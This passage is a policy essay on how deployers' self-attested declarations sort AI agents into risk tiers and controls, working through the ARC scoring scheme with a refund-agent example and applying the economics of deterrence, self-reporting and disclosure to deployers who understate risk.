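# Self-attestation as a foundation for governing deployed AI agents

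## What deployers declare about their agents and how the answers set controls

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, with some independence from the person who set the task. It may send messages, change files or move money. Some agents need outside testing or a human signature on every consequential step, while others can run with little more than a log, so anyone who wants to govern agents has to sort them first. Many schemes start by asking the organisation that uses the agent to describe it. A scheme relies on self-attestation if it treats the signed description as true unless someone checks it. Other fields call this self-certification or self-assessment.

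For example, a wholesaler that sells kitchen equipment to restaurants might use a customer-service agent to answer account holders who write in through a portal about late deliveries and broken mixers. The agent can read the order database and issue refunds by posting them to the accounts ledger, from which the finance system pays them out. It handles refunds of up to $500 alone, but for larger ones it stops and asks a member of the service team. One employee watches the queue and can halt the agent at any time.

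*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the parts of such an agent. A large language model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. Software around the model, the "harness", turns the model's output into actions and can include approval checkpoints such as the $500 limit. Further software, the "scaffold", gives the model access to particular tools. Much of the refund agent's risk therefore comes from parts that the wholesaler chose, such as the tool that lets it issue refunds.

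The wholesaler is the agent's deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work and configures its tools, permissions and supervision. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system or places it on the market. Here the provider is the company behind the language model, and perhaps also a software firm that sold the wholesaler the agent as a product. One company can be both provider and deployer. A declaration is the deployer's statement of what its agent is, what it can do and what contains it. A control is a measure required for the agent's risk class, such as human approval, logging or outside testing. A third-party assessment is a check of the declaration by someone other than the deployer, even if the deployer chooses and pays the assessor.

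Security engineers use "attestation" differently. In remote attestation, a machine produces a cryptographic proof of which software it is running, and a distant party can verify that proof. Reid and colleagues similarly define attestation as a verifiable claim that others can use without trusting whoever issued it. A self-attestation, by contrast, can be trusted only as much as its signer. The two also cover different facts. Remote attestation could show that the wholesaler runs a particular version of the agent's software, but not whether the employee assigned to watch the queue actually does so.

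### From answers to controls

Schemes that start from a declaration follow roughly the same sequence:

1. The deployer answers questions about the agent.
2. A scoring rule converts the answers into a risk tier, such as low, medium or high.
3. The tier determines which controls the deployer must put in place and pay for.
4. Someone compares the answers with the agent, or nobody does.

The questions are similar across schemes. In *Agentic AI Readiness Checklist for Enterprise Teams*, Saxena says a company should know which actions the system can initiate independently, who is accountable for them, which ones need approval, what data the system can reach, and whether anyone has tested the shutdown mechanism. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) tells organisations to start with the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions and the agent's level of autonomy. The EU's AI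 Act also leaves part of the classification to the company concerned.

Schemes differ more in how they check deployers' answers. The risk-assessment template in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) requires "evidence, not assertion" in every row, and a new assessment whenever the agent's authority changes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) sets the amount of evidence by tier and allows lightweight self-assessment for low-tier deployments. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) places the unverified inventory at the bottom of a scale, with independent verification at the top.

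Tying scrutiny to the tier reserves most of assessors' scarce time for agents rated as dangerous, but the tier comes from the deployer's own answers. An agent wrongly placed in the low tier therefore also gets the lightest check, and the mistake has a good chance of going unnoticed.

### Why schemes ask the deployer at all

There is a strong case for starting with the deployer, who knows the most about how the agent is set up. The refund agent's risk comes from its configuration, which includes the $500 limit, the permission to post to the ledger, and the habits of the employee on the queue. The company that built the language model sees little of this, and outsiders see less. MIT's *The AI Agent Index* (2025) shows gaps in what outsiders can learn even about famous products. Seven subject-matter experts tried to fill in 45 fields on each of 30 prominent agents, using public material and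 correspondence with developers. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields, and the gaps clustered in safety and in how agents interact with the wider web. The wholesaler's settings are not a documented product, so outsiders will learn about them only if someone asks the wholesaler.

Answering a questionnaire also takes employees relatively little time, whereas an outside assessor must first get access to the system and then learn how it works. A scheme that tried to assess every agent this way would soon run out of assessors and have to choose which agents to inspect, presumably based on some description of them. A questionnaire can cover every agent, including those nobody would have thought to inspect. The deployer can also fill it in again whenever the agent changes. Saxena notes that companies update models, prompts and tools in small, frequent steps, so it is hard to say when a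 system has become a different one.

A signed declaration also makes someone accountable. If a flaw in the refund agent costs the wholesaler's lender or insurer money, the wholesaler can't say that nobody asked what the agent could do, because a named person stated on a known date whether it could move money and has to stand by that answer. Signing also has an effect before anything goes wrong. Some wrong declarations are lies, but others are made by people who didn't check, and being asked who can shut the agent down may be the first time anyone at the company tries to find out.

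NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, wrote *Independent Evaluations* (2024) after a public consultation. The report credits self-assessments with better access to the relevant material than independent evaluations and, as of March 2024, more mature methods. It also says companies may assess themselves less rigorously if they expect to publish the results. It treats self-assessments as the usual starting point for independent ones because a declaration gives an auditor specific statements to test.

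All of these are good reasons to ask the deployer, but NTIA argues against relying on the answer unchecked. It considers self-assessments "unlikely to be sufficient" because organisations may go easier on themselves than outsiders would, and because other fields have found independent evaluation necessary. If only the wholesaler knows how its agent works, it is best placed to answer, but nobody else can easily tell if its declaration is wrong.

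### The TrustX framework and the refund agent

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, July 2026) shows how much can depend on one answer. It presents a scoring scheme from the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that builds governance tools for companies. The deployer scores its agent 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) on each of twelve dimensions, and separately picks one of five autonomy levels.

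The levels come from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who name each level after the role that remains for the user:

- L1, operator: the user directs the work and calls on the agent when needed.
- L2, collaborator: the two plan and work together, and the user can take over at any moment.
- L3, consultant: the agent leads, and asks the user for preferences and expertise.
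- L4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it cannot get past an obstacle or needs sign-off on a consequential action.
- L5, observer: the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy level is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent that must ask before each step has low autonomy. The refund agent, which asks only about refunds above $500, is at L4.

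ARC then places an agent in the low-risk tier if every dimension scores 1. The agent is medium risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is 1.5 or more, and high risk if any dimension scores 3 or its autonomy level is L5. An autonomy level of L3 or L4 raises a borderline agent from low to medium risk.

Liu and colleagues say that the average helps to separate medium from low, but in the rule as they state it the average never decides anything. If all twelve scores are 1, the average is 1. If the average reaches 1.5, at least one score must be 2 or higher, and that already makes the agent medium. Leaving the autonomy level aside, the tier is simply the highest of the twelve scores:

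tier = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₁₂)

Here is an honest scoring of the refund agent.

| Dimension | What is true of the refund agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts alone, but an employee can intervene | 2 |
| Decision scope | Decides one ticket at a time | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Chains several steps: look up, decide, refund, reply | 2 |
| Action authority | Executes refunds | 3 |
| System reach | Several internal systems, none outside the company | 2 |
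| Blast radius | A fault could affect one department's accounts | 2 |
| Persistence | Keeps memory within a session | 2 |
| Reversibility | The wholesaler can re-invoice, with some losses | 2 |
| Control authority | Directs no other agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Confidential order and account records | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Does not combine data across customers | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Portal replies and ledger entries only | 2 |

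The scores total 22 and average 1.83. The 3 for action authority, which ARC reserves for "full transaction execution authority", makes the agent high risk. ARC's controls for that tier include third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and the board may need to approve the agent before it goes live.

Now suppose the employee with the form reasons instead that the agent only writes entries in a ledger and the finance system moves the money. Under ARC, the authority to "create/modify content" scores a 2, which seems to fit. The total drops to 21, the average to 1.75 and the highest score to 2. The agent is now rated medium risk, although it still pays out $500 at a time without asking anyone. The controls for that tier are limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and enhanced monitoring. Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to the regulator and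 the possible board decision are no longer required, which removes a good part of the cost.

Third-party validation is the most important of the controls that disappear, because it would have brought in an outsider who might have noticed the refunds. The one partial safeguard left is ARC's separate checklist of additional risk factors, which includes financial transaction processing. Ticking that box can add recommended controls but does not affect the tier. If a wholesaler scored action authority at 2 and ticked the box, the contradiction would be visible on its form, but the published rule has no step for acting on it.

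A deployer can also get from 3 to 2 honestly, by changing the agent. Saxena describes a large financial institution that let its agents retrieve and synthesise information but not approve transactions. The wholesaler could likewise withdraw the agent's right to post to the ledger and have it draft refunds for an employee to release. A tier system ought to encourage this kind of redesign, but the redesigned agent and the misdescribed one can have the same scores.

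Liu and colleagues chose the highest-score rule because they believe "no amount of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk property". One of their examples supports this view: a decision-support system that handles regulated data but averages only 1.42, so a plain average would have hidden the risk. They also consider the objection that the rule is too strict and could hold back useful tools, and reply that early attention to a serious risk helps a product last.

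Under the highest-score rule, the tier can depend entirely on one answer. If an agent has only a single 3, lowering that score by a point can move the agent down a whole tier, whereas a one-point change under a plain average moves the result by one twelfth, about 0.08. In Liu and colleagues' illustrative profiles, decision-support systems have one 3, tool-using agents have two, and autonomous and physical agents have four each as well as L5. The classification is therefore least robust for agents that are dangerous in just one respect, like this refund agent. A shop that served the general public would find it harder to lower its refund agent's tier, because ARC scores a "public-facing" blast radius at 3 and the shop would have to get two answers wrong.

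A wrong answer of this kind can be an honest mistake. Liu and colleagues define transaction agents as ones that can execute financial or commercial actions, but give them a 1 for action authority, the score for "read-only or advisory" systems. That group is placed in the medium tier. Customer-service agents that resolve tickets independently fall under another group, autonomous agents, which is placed in the high tier. The wholesaler's agent fits both descriptions. The profiles are only illustrative, and Liu and colleagues warn readers to score the specific system instead of inferring a tier from its type. Still, if they could give a 1 to agents that execute transactions, a hurried employee could honestly give a 2.

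### Questions of fact and questions of judgment

Some answers are plain facts about an agent's configuration. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose a machine-readable inventory of these facts, covering the agent's tools and the permissions, credentials, approval gates and logs that go with them. They filled it in for 13 open-source agents and then made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval gate or switching off logging. A program that compared the versions identified the type of every change. Because the program only compared records with each other, the test shows that software can track such facts once somebody has written them down, but not that the records match a running agent.

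Anyone with access to the refund agent's settings can check whether its credentials allow it to post refunds to the ledger. If the wholesaler declares "no", the declaration is provably false. This makes action authority a better question than it first appears. People could still argue about whether a ledger entry counts as a transaction, but asking "Can the agent cause money to leave the company without a person's approval?" would remove most of that ambiguity.

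Other answers require someone to imagine what could go wrong. The wholesaler can re-invoice a restaurant that received too much, unless the restaurant has closed in the meantime, so a deployer could call the mistake either partially reversible or irreversible. A single mistaken refund costs at most $500, but if customers discover a phrase that reliably produces refunds and share it on a Friday evening, the loss depends on when somebody notices. One honest person could score the blast radius at 1 and another at 3 because they made different assumptions about how long that would take.

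Human review is even harder to verify, because the deployer's answer can be wrong even when the configuration is right. The settings show that refunds above $500 go to an employee, but not whether the employee reads them. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at L4, where people who only approve things tend to lose interest. If the employee clicks "approve" two hundred times a shift, the agent is close to L5 in practice, and L5 alone would make it high risk under ARC. Checking this would require approval records that show how long each decision took and how often the employee said no.

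In their scale, Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which for the refund agent is the customer. Read literally, this means a customer who clicks "accept refund" has approved the action. That approval doesn't check whether the refund was right, so a deployer that uses the scale to assess risk has to read "user" as the employee who supervises the agent.

A deployer's answer can also be true when given but later become outdated. According to MIT's index, companies set up agents on enterprise platforms at L1 or L2, with a person directing each step, but the finished agents often run at L3 to L5, triggered by events such as an incoming email, with no human involved. A deployer that fills in its form during the design phase may therefore describe much more supervision than the agent will have in use.

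Feng and colleagues propose that a third-party body, rather than the developer, certify an agent's autonomy level. The body would run its own tests before issuing an "autonomy certificate" and would require a renewal when the agent's tools or environment change. In their suggested test, the agent starts with no human help and gets a little more in each round until it passes a set threshold. The least human involvement it needs to pass determines its level. ARC uses the same five levels without the test, and lets the person filling in the form select whichever seems most appropriate.

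### Whether two assessors would agree

Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation of ARC and accept that different users may get different results. They do not report testing how often two assessors agree or comparing the tiers with actual incidents. Evidence on agreement has to come from other rubrics.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) scores security controls from 0 to 3 using engineering records such as configuration files and scan reports. Two assessors gave the same score to 18 of 30 controls. They differed mostly where a document described a control but nothing showed that anyone enforced it. Self-attested answers normally lack that evidence too.

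*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, reports much higher agreement. Eight raters scored the severity of threats to the protocol, and pairs of raters chose the same severity band about 92% of the time. They had first practised on two examples. The questionnaire also fixed the system's architecture, so they only had to rate consequences, without establishing any facts themselves.

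Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, found a similar gap within a single scheme. They used language models to rate the code and documentation of 30 public agents, and fixed rules to turn the ratings into a maturity level. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. When the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 stayed the same. The second result is more informative, because models from one family may well agree with each other more than people would, so the first probably overstates how reliable the levels are. Naik and colleagues also record separately whether documents describe a capability or runs demonstrate it, and an agent without evidence from runs cannot rise above the second of their seven stripes.

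These are small studies of different rubrics, and none of them tested ARC. They suggest that people agree fairly well about what a given set of facts implies, but much less well when each must first work out the facts. Even when the facts are agreed, the tier can depend on the scoring formula. Dutta and Moharir ran two formulas over the same inventories and got broadly similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.73, but the formulas gave the same risk label only 46% of the time. They therefore recommend their score for deciding which agents to review first, not for certification. Agreement also doesn't make a score correct, since two employees of the wholesaler could both rate writing to a ledger as a 2 and both be wrong.

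It is not known whether agents that ARC rates high go on to cause more harm than those it rates medium. Responsible AI Institute, which is behind ARC, does not present a completed questionnaire as sufficient. Its *From AI Ambition to AI Assurance* tells companies to "replace self-attestation with independent assurance", meaning the institute's own TrustX validation and badge, so the institute stands to benefit if companies follow the advice. In June 2026 it launched a programme for banks, to which U.S. Bank and NatWest are contributing real deployments. Its *TrustX for Finance* promises a testing environment that records how agents behave under real and adversarial conditions before they go live. If the participants publish their results alongside the tiers that the questionnaire gave the same agents, the comparison would be the first real test of the questionnaire.

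## Why a deployer may understate risk, and when it tells the truth

Suppose the high-risk tier would cost the wholesaler $200,000 more than the medium tier, mostly for outside validation and continuous monitoring. Under ARC, the refund agent's tier depends on a single answer, so falsifying one point would save the wholesaler $200,000. Whether that makes financial sense depends on how likely the wholesaler is to be caught and what it would then lose.

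In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) analysed law-breaking in these terms, treating the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment as things a government can choose. In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the idea to people deciding how much income to declare, and Sandmo later dated the formal theory of tax evasion to their article. Agent declarations resemble tax returns in that whoever fills in the form knows the facts better than the authority does, and an honest answer costs them money.

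### When understating pays

Let B be what a deployer saves by understating, p the detection probability (the chance that someone finds out within a stated period) and F the fine. With probability 1 − p nobody finds out and the deployer keeps B. With probability p it loses the saving and pays F. An honest deployer gets neither, so understating pays on average when

(1 − p)B > pF

and honesty therefore needs

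F > B(1 − p)/p

For B = $200,000, the required fine depends heavily on the chance of detection.

| Detection probability | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | $19.8 million |
| 5% | $3.8 million |
| 20% | $800,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 |

If the deployer could keep the saving even after an inspector caught it, the fine at 5% would have to exceed $4 million.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) restates the conclusion Becker drew from this trade-off, that the cheapest way to deter people is to inspect rarely and fine heavily, because inspections cost money and collecting a larger fine costs society little. By this reasoning, a scheme should use the 5% row rather than the 50% row, because it gets the same deterrence from about a tenth of the inspections.

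That conclusion assumes, among other things, that the deployer is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome. *An Evasive Topic*, a later review of the tax literature, describes Allingham and Sandmo's taxpayer as risk-averse. A smaller fine is enough to deter someone who is risk-averse. If a company worth $5 million values money logarithmically, a common way to model risk aversion, and the detection probability is 5%, a fine of about $2.6 million would keep it honest, compared with $3.8 million if it were risk-neutral.

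The formula also holds only if the deployer can pay. If the wholesaler could raise only $1 million, a larger fine would add no deterrence, so the detection probability would have to exceed 16.7%. Lost reputation acts as an extra fine. If exposure would cost the wholesaler $2 million in contracts, the official fine only has to exceed $1.8 million, provided that customers hear about the case.

An employee's interests can also differ from the company's. Someone whose bonus depends on launching the agent by June benefits immediately from a lower risk tier, and may have left by the time anyone checks.

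Deterrence depends on the deployer's own estimate of p, which may be far from the average. Kaplow and Shavell point out that some people underestimate the probability or size of the penalty, while others know that detection is unlikely in their circumstances. A wholesaler whose employee approves refunds without reading them may reasonably think that no outsider will ever notice.

Mistakes by inspectors also weaken deterrence. Suppose they miss 30% of the false declarations they examine and wrongly condemn 10% of the true ones. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the difference between the fines a dishonest and an honest deployer can expect falls to 60% of what it would be with perfect inspectors. Wrongful findings contribute to this drop because honest deployers can be fined too. Such mistakes could matter a great deal for agents, given how often Huang and colleagues' two assessors disagreed.

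Vague questions have a similar effect. The wholesaler's employee might see only a one-in-five chance that an inspector who looked at the ledger answer would call it false. The 5% chance of detection then becomes a 1% chance of punishment, and the fine needed rises from $3.8 million to $19.8 million. Rewriting the question to have one clear answer would be much easier than raising the fine fivefold.

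### Agents just above a line

A deployer saves by getting an agent into a less strict tier, so the temptation to understate risk is greatest for agents just over the boundary. Under ARC, a deployer saves as much by giving one false answer for an agent with one 3 as by giving four for an agent with four 3s.

Each false answer gives an inspector another chance to catch the deployer. If each has an independent 5% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one of four is discovered is 18.5%. A $1 million fine would then deter a deployer that has to lie four times, since a fine of about $880,000 would be enough, but it would fall far short of deterring one that has to lie only once.

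A scheme could reduce this effect by raising the cost of controls gradually with the score. If each point added $20,000 of controls, understating the score by one point would save $20,000, and at 5% detection a fine above $380,000 would deter it. But every deployer would then have a small incentive to understate its score, including those far from a boundary. Gradual scoring also makes it easier for low scores to offset a serious danger, which Liu and colleagues designed their rule to prevent.

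Deployers may be tempted to understate risk at some tier boundaries because they can cross them without changing a setting. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* has its own autonomy scale. At T2 a person approves every material action, and at T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. An agent with an approval button could be in either tier, so the paper proposes classifying it by its approval logs and moving it to T3 if they show people approving by reflex.

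Competition increases the pressure to understate risk. Suppose a rival understates, avoids the $200,000 and uses the money to undercut the wholesaler, which loses $150,000 in profit by staying honest. Understating is now worth $350,000 to the wholesaler, and at 5% detection the fine must exceed $6.65 million to deter it. The wholesaler faces the same pressure if it wrongly believes that the rival is lying. Rivals could also help expose false declarations, since they would gain from a cheating competitor's punishment, but only if they can see the declaration and have some way of knowing what the agent does.

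### Lying, not looking and honest error

Fines work best against deliberate lies. An employee who has watched the agent pay refunds and still scores its authority at 2 knows the true answer and has chosen not to give it. A bigger fine or a higher chance of detection could change that choice.

Often the deployer doesn't know the true answer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* says that teams do not always fully measure the reach of their agents. It predicts that institutions that test their deployments will find documented controls that nobody configured, and permissions broader than their own policies allow. Some of this is neglect, but a deployer may also avoid checking because it suspects what it would find. The remedy is to make not knowing worse for the deployer than knowing, for instance by requiring a test or by giving "we don't know" the worst score. Under the paper's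 proposal, an agent whose boundaries nobody has specified counts as "unprofiled", and the institution must fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

Deployers also make honest mistakes, and some answers become false after someone signs them. The wholesaler might complete its form correctly in January, and then in March a developer might give the agent a tool that changes customers' bank details. Fines can make people check more carefully, but they can't deter an error that nobody knows about. Clear questions help prevent mistakes, and answers that have gone out of date can be dealt with by setting expiry dates. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists changes that would ordinarily void a profile, such as a more consequential kind of action, the removal of a critical control or a new model that could alter tested behaviour. Its two sample profiles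 last a month at most.

An inspector who finds a 2 that should have been a 3 can't tell from the form whether the deployer lied or made a mistake. If the scheme treats every wrong answer as a lie, it punishes careful people for their mistakes, but if it accepts every excuse, liars will claim they were confused. Punishing only deployers who knew their answers were wrong is a compromise that gives them a reason to avoid finding out.

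### Why a firm might prefer not to look

In the 1990s the Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol into the air. Colorado would never have known about the emissions without the review, but after Coors disclosed them, the state health department sought more than $1 million in fines. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the case to explain why companies are reluctant to investigate themselves.

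In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a firm first decides whether to investigate, and then whether to fix what it finds. Investigating also makes the regulator more likely to learn of a problem, because it leaves documents and creates potential whistleblowers. In their illustration, the chance of detection is 30% for a firm that has investigated and 15% for one that hasn't.

Suppose the problem does $100,000 of harm. A regulator that wants firms to fix what they find sets the fine at about $333,000, so that a firm that has investigated expects to pay 30% of it, or $100,000. That firm will make a repair that costs $70,000. But a firm that never investigates expects to pay only 15% of the fine, or $50,000. This is less than the cost of the repair, even before the cost of investigating, so the firm prefers not to investigate.

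If the repair would cost $150,000, it isn't worth making, and the only financial effect of investigating is to double the expected fine. Doubling the fine for everyone doesn't solve this, because a firm that investigated would then expect to pay $200,000 for $100,000 of harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico's ideal solution is to set two fines, about $333,000 for firms that investigated and $667,000 for those that did not. A firm then expects to pay $100,000 either way, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant.

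Regulators usually can't see whether a firm investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico look for visible signs, such as how the regulator found out about the violation. In their example, inspectors who catch a firm that investigated find a revealing document 70% of the time, compared with 20% for a firm that didn't. The fine should therefore be lower when inspectors find such a document. The article puts the lower fine at "one-third of the harm", but its probabilities require one and a third times the harm, or $133,000 here. Without a document, the fine is eight times the harm, or $800,000. Both kinds of firm then expect to pay $100,000.

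They also propose an extra fine for any problem the firm would have fixed had it known about it. This reverses the usual approach in criminal law, which punishes people more severely for what they knew. The regulator would have to estimate what the repair would have cost, which should be fairly easy when the repair is withdrawing a permission. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy instead reduces fines for firms that disclose and correct what they find.

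The same problem could easily arise with agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends testing human review by slipping harmless but wrong proposals into the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the wholesaler planted twenty bad refunds and its employee approved fourteen, it would have written proof that its declared safeguard doesn't work. A competitor that never ran the test could honestly sign the same declaration, and would look better on a form with the question "Are you aware of any failures of human review?" The wholesaler would look better if the form instead required the number of planted errors its reviewers caught last quarter, with a blank treated as zero.

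### When silence looks bad

Under some conditions, firms disclose the truth without any threat of a fine. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing or say that a box contains "at least" some number, but cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six, so the seller does best by stating the true number, even when it is low.

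Economists call this process unraveling. For example, five deployers might have controls that deserve scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If all of them stay silent, buyers assume each deserves the average, which is 3. The deployers with a 4 and a 5 then prove their scores, and the average of the silent ones falls to 2. Now the deployer with a 3 has reason to prove its score, which lowers the average to 1.5, and so the deployer with a 2 does the same. Only the worst deployer stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that its score is 1.

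Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for what he calls persuasion games, in which a salesman or a regulated firm chooses what to show a decision-maker. The decision-maker's best policy is "extreme skepticism", or assuming that any missing information is very unfavourable. This works only if the decision-maker can tell that information is missing.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The seller then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume the rest are no better than the weakest one presented. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists 55 possible controls. A deployer that picks ten of them for a sales presentation has probably picked its best ten, and the buyer should assume the other 45 are no better than the weakest of those ten.

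Both theories depend on statements that somebody can verify. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist. "The agent's credentials cannot post to the ledger" is like the diamond's weight, while "our staff supervise the agent closely" is more like the boast. Grossman shows that when quality is too hard to verify, a warranty can take the place of a verifiable statement, provided it covers an event people can easily observe, such as a car breaking down. The wholesaler can't easily prove to a restaurant that its supervision is good, but it could promise to correct any wrong refund at its own expense.

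The theories also depend on an audience that notices silence and draws the right conclusion from it. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with 324 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or said nothing. The other player then guessed the number and earned more for a more accurate guess, while the first player earned more for a higher one.

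If unraveling were complete, everyone with a 2 or more would report it. Senders reported about 95% of 4s and 5s and more than 80% of 3s, but only 44.5% of 2s. In the sessions without feedback, senders with a 2 did better by hiding it, because guessers were too trusting and guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average when a sender stayed silent. Many people who shrewdly hid low numbers as senders failed, as guessers, to suspect others of doing the same.

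Telling players the true number after every round made a large difference. The average guess after a silence fell to 1.9, and behaviour eventually matched the theory. Showing players, late in the session, overall statistics on what senders had disclosed was not enough.

This suggests that voluntary disclosure will work badly for most buyers of agent services. People needed immediate and repeated feedback to become sceptical enough, even though the game was simple and lying was impossible. A restaurant that deals with an undisclosed refund agent may never find out how the agent was supervised. Insurers might do better because they see many deployers and learn from claims, but they would often have to wait years for that feedback.

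Unraveling also assumes that firms know the facts about themselves. Jin and colleagues mention earlier theoretical work in which sellers avoid gathering data on quality so that nobody can later demand it.

### Claims that nobody can check

Most answers on a self-attested form don't meet Grossman's condition, because the deployer can write whatever it likes. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages can still carry some information if the two sides want roughly the same thing.

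Their standard example can be adapted to agents. Suppose risk runs from 0 to 100, every level is equally likely, and both sides dislike large errors much more than small ones. The regulator wants to treat each agent according to its true risk, while the deployer wants treatment that is 10 points more lenient. The regulator can't rely on exact scores, because the deployer would understate them and the regulator would correct for that. The most informative message the regulator can believe is whether the risk is above or below 70. If an agent's risk is 70, the deployer would like it to be treated as a 60. The regulator treats the lower group as a 35 and the upper group as an 85, which are equally far from 60, so the deployer gains nothing by reporting one group instead of the other. If the deployer wants 25 points of leniency or more, it can't credibly communicate anything about the risk.

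A deployer that only wants the lowest possible tier would declare the same thing whatever the truth, so its unchecked declaration contains no information, however many questions the form contains. Actual declarations are probably more informative, because some people dislike lying and a signature can matter in court. But any information beyond what honest people volunteer has to come from the possibility of a check.

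Commercial pressure can push a deployer to describe its controls in more detail, but not necessarily more accurately. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* predicts that customers, suppliers and other banks will accept an agent more readily when they have evidence of the controls on it. A supplier that wants a bank's business may therefore be keen to declare human approval, full logging and a tested off-switch. If the bank can test these controls, suppliers with good ones have a reason to prove it, and unraveling can begin. If the bank can't test them, a supplier with poor controls will describe the same safeguards, which may not exist.

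The deterrence condition also applies here, where B is the profit from the sale. If a false claim about human approval wins a contract worth $500,000 in profit, and the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must exceed $9.5 million to deter the claim. Demand from buyers can therefore give a deployer a stronger reason to misstate its controls than the cost of a higher tier does.

### Lower fines for those who come forward

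Some deployers will discover that a declaration they signed is false, or will regret having lied. According to Kaplow and Shavell, such people will report themselves if the certain penalty for doing so is no greater than the expected penalty for staying quiet.

Suppose a deployer that stays quiet has a 5% chance of being caught and losing $4 million, made up of a $3.8 million fine and the $200,000 it saved. Its expected loss is $200,000, so it will come forward if doing so costs no more than that, which is 95% less than it would lose if caught. If coming forward also means giving back the $200,000 saving, any added fine would make staying quiet less expensive. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss would be $800,000, and the scheme could take back the saving and still charge $600,000.

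In the model, such generous discounts don't encourage deployers to understate risk, because a deployer considering a false declaration expects to lose $200,000 whether it later confesses or risks being caught. A risk-averse deployer would pay somewhat more than that to avoid the uncertainty.

Self-reporting benefits the authority because it no longer has to examine deployers who confess. Suppose 400 of 1,000 deployers have understated their risk, and the authority examines 5% of deployers at $20,000 each. Without self-reporting, it makes 50 examinations for $1 million. If all 400 come forward, it examines 5% of the other 600 and spends $600,000. But processing confessions also costs money. Kaplow and Shavell's formula implies that if each payment costs $1,000 to collect, the saving shrinks from $400,000 to $20,000, and at $2,000 per payment the authority loses money. Self-reporting saves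 the most where the authority would otherwise carry out many expensive examinations.

Kaplow and Shavell think that actual discounts for confessing are often too small to make it worthwhile. Self-reporting also can't reveal violations that a firm doesn't know about, so by itself it does nothing about deployers that avoid looking for them. Pfaff and Sanchirico add that a firm might confess to a minor problem in the hope that the regulator won't look for a serious one. The regulator must still be able to inspect, because no firm will pay $200,000 to avoid an inspection it knows will never happen.

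Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to harmful acts of differing seriousness. Under the cheapest scheme, enforcers most often examine people who report no harm. They examine people less often the more harm they admit to, and never examine those who admit to the worst, since nobody gains by exaggerating their own guilt. Schemes for AI agents that require less evidence in the low tier do the opposite. High-tier agents still need testing because their controls may fail, but a deployer has little reason to falsely declare an agent high risk. Inspectors looking for false declarations should therefore mostly examine agents declared low risk.

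## AI laws that let companies classify their own systems

Two existing laws let companies decide whether strict rules apply to their AI systems. Under the EU's AI Act, a company can exempt a system from the high-risk class, but it must write down its reasons and register the system. Under New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools, an employer can conclude that the law doesn't apply and doesn't have to tell anyone. The city has enforced its law since July 2023, so there is some evidence of how employers behave. The EU's rules for these high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so for now the only sources are the legal text and the official guidance.

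### The EU exemption step by step

The AI Act classifies most systems by their purpose. Under Article 6, a system counts as high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, follow a separate route without the exemption in Article 6(3). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the Annex III list as exhaustive. The wholesaler's refund agent is high risk under ARC because it can pay out money, but Annex III doesn't cover it because refunding restaurants isn't a listed use.

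Recruitment is a listed use, so an agent that handled applications for the wholesaler's warehouse jobs would be high-risk by default. Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt it by showing that it meets one of four conditions. The table pairs each condition with examples based on the draft guidelines.

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
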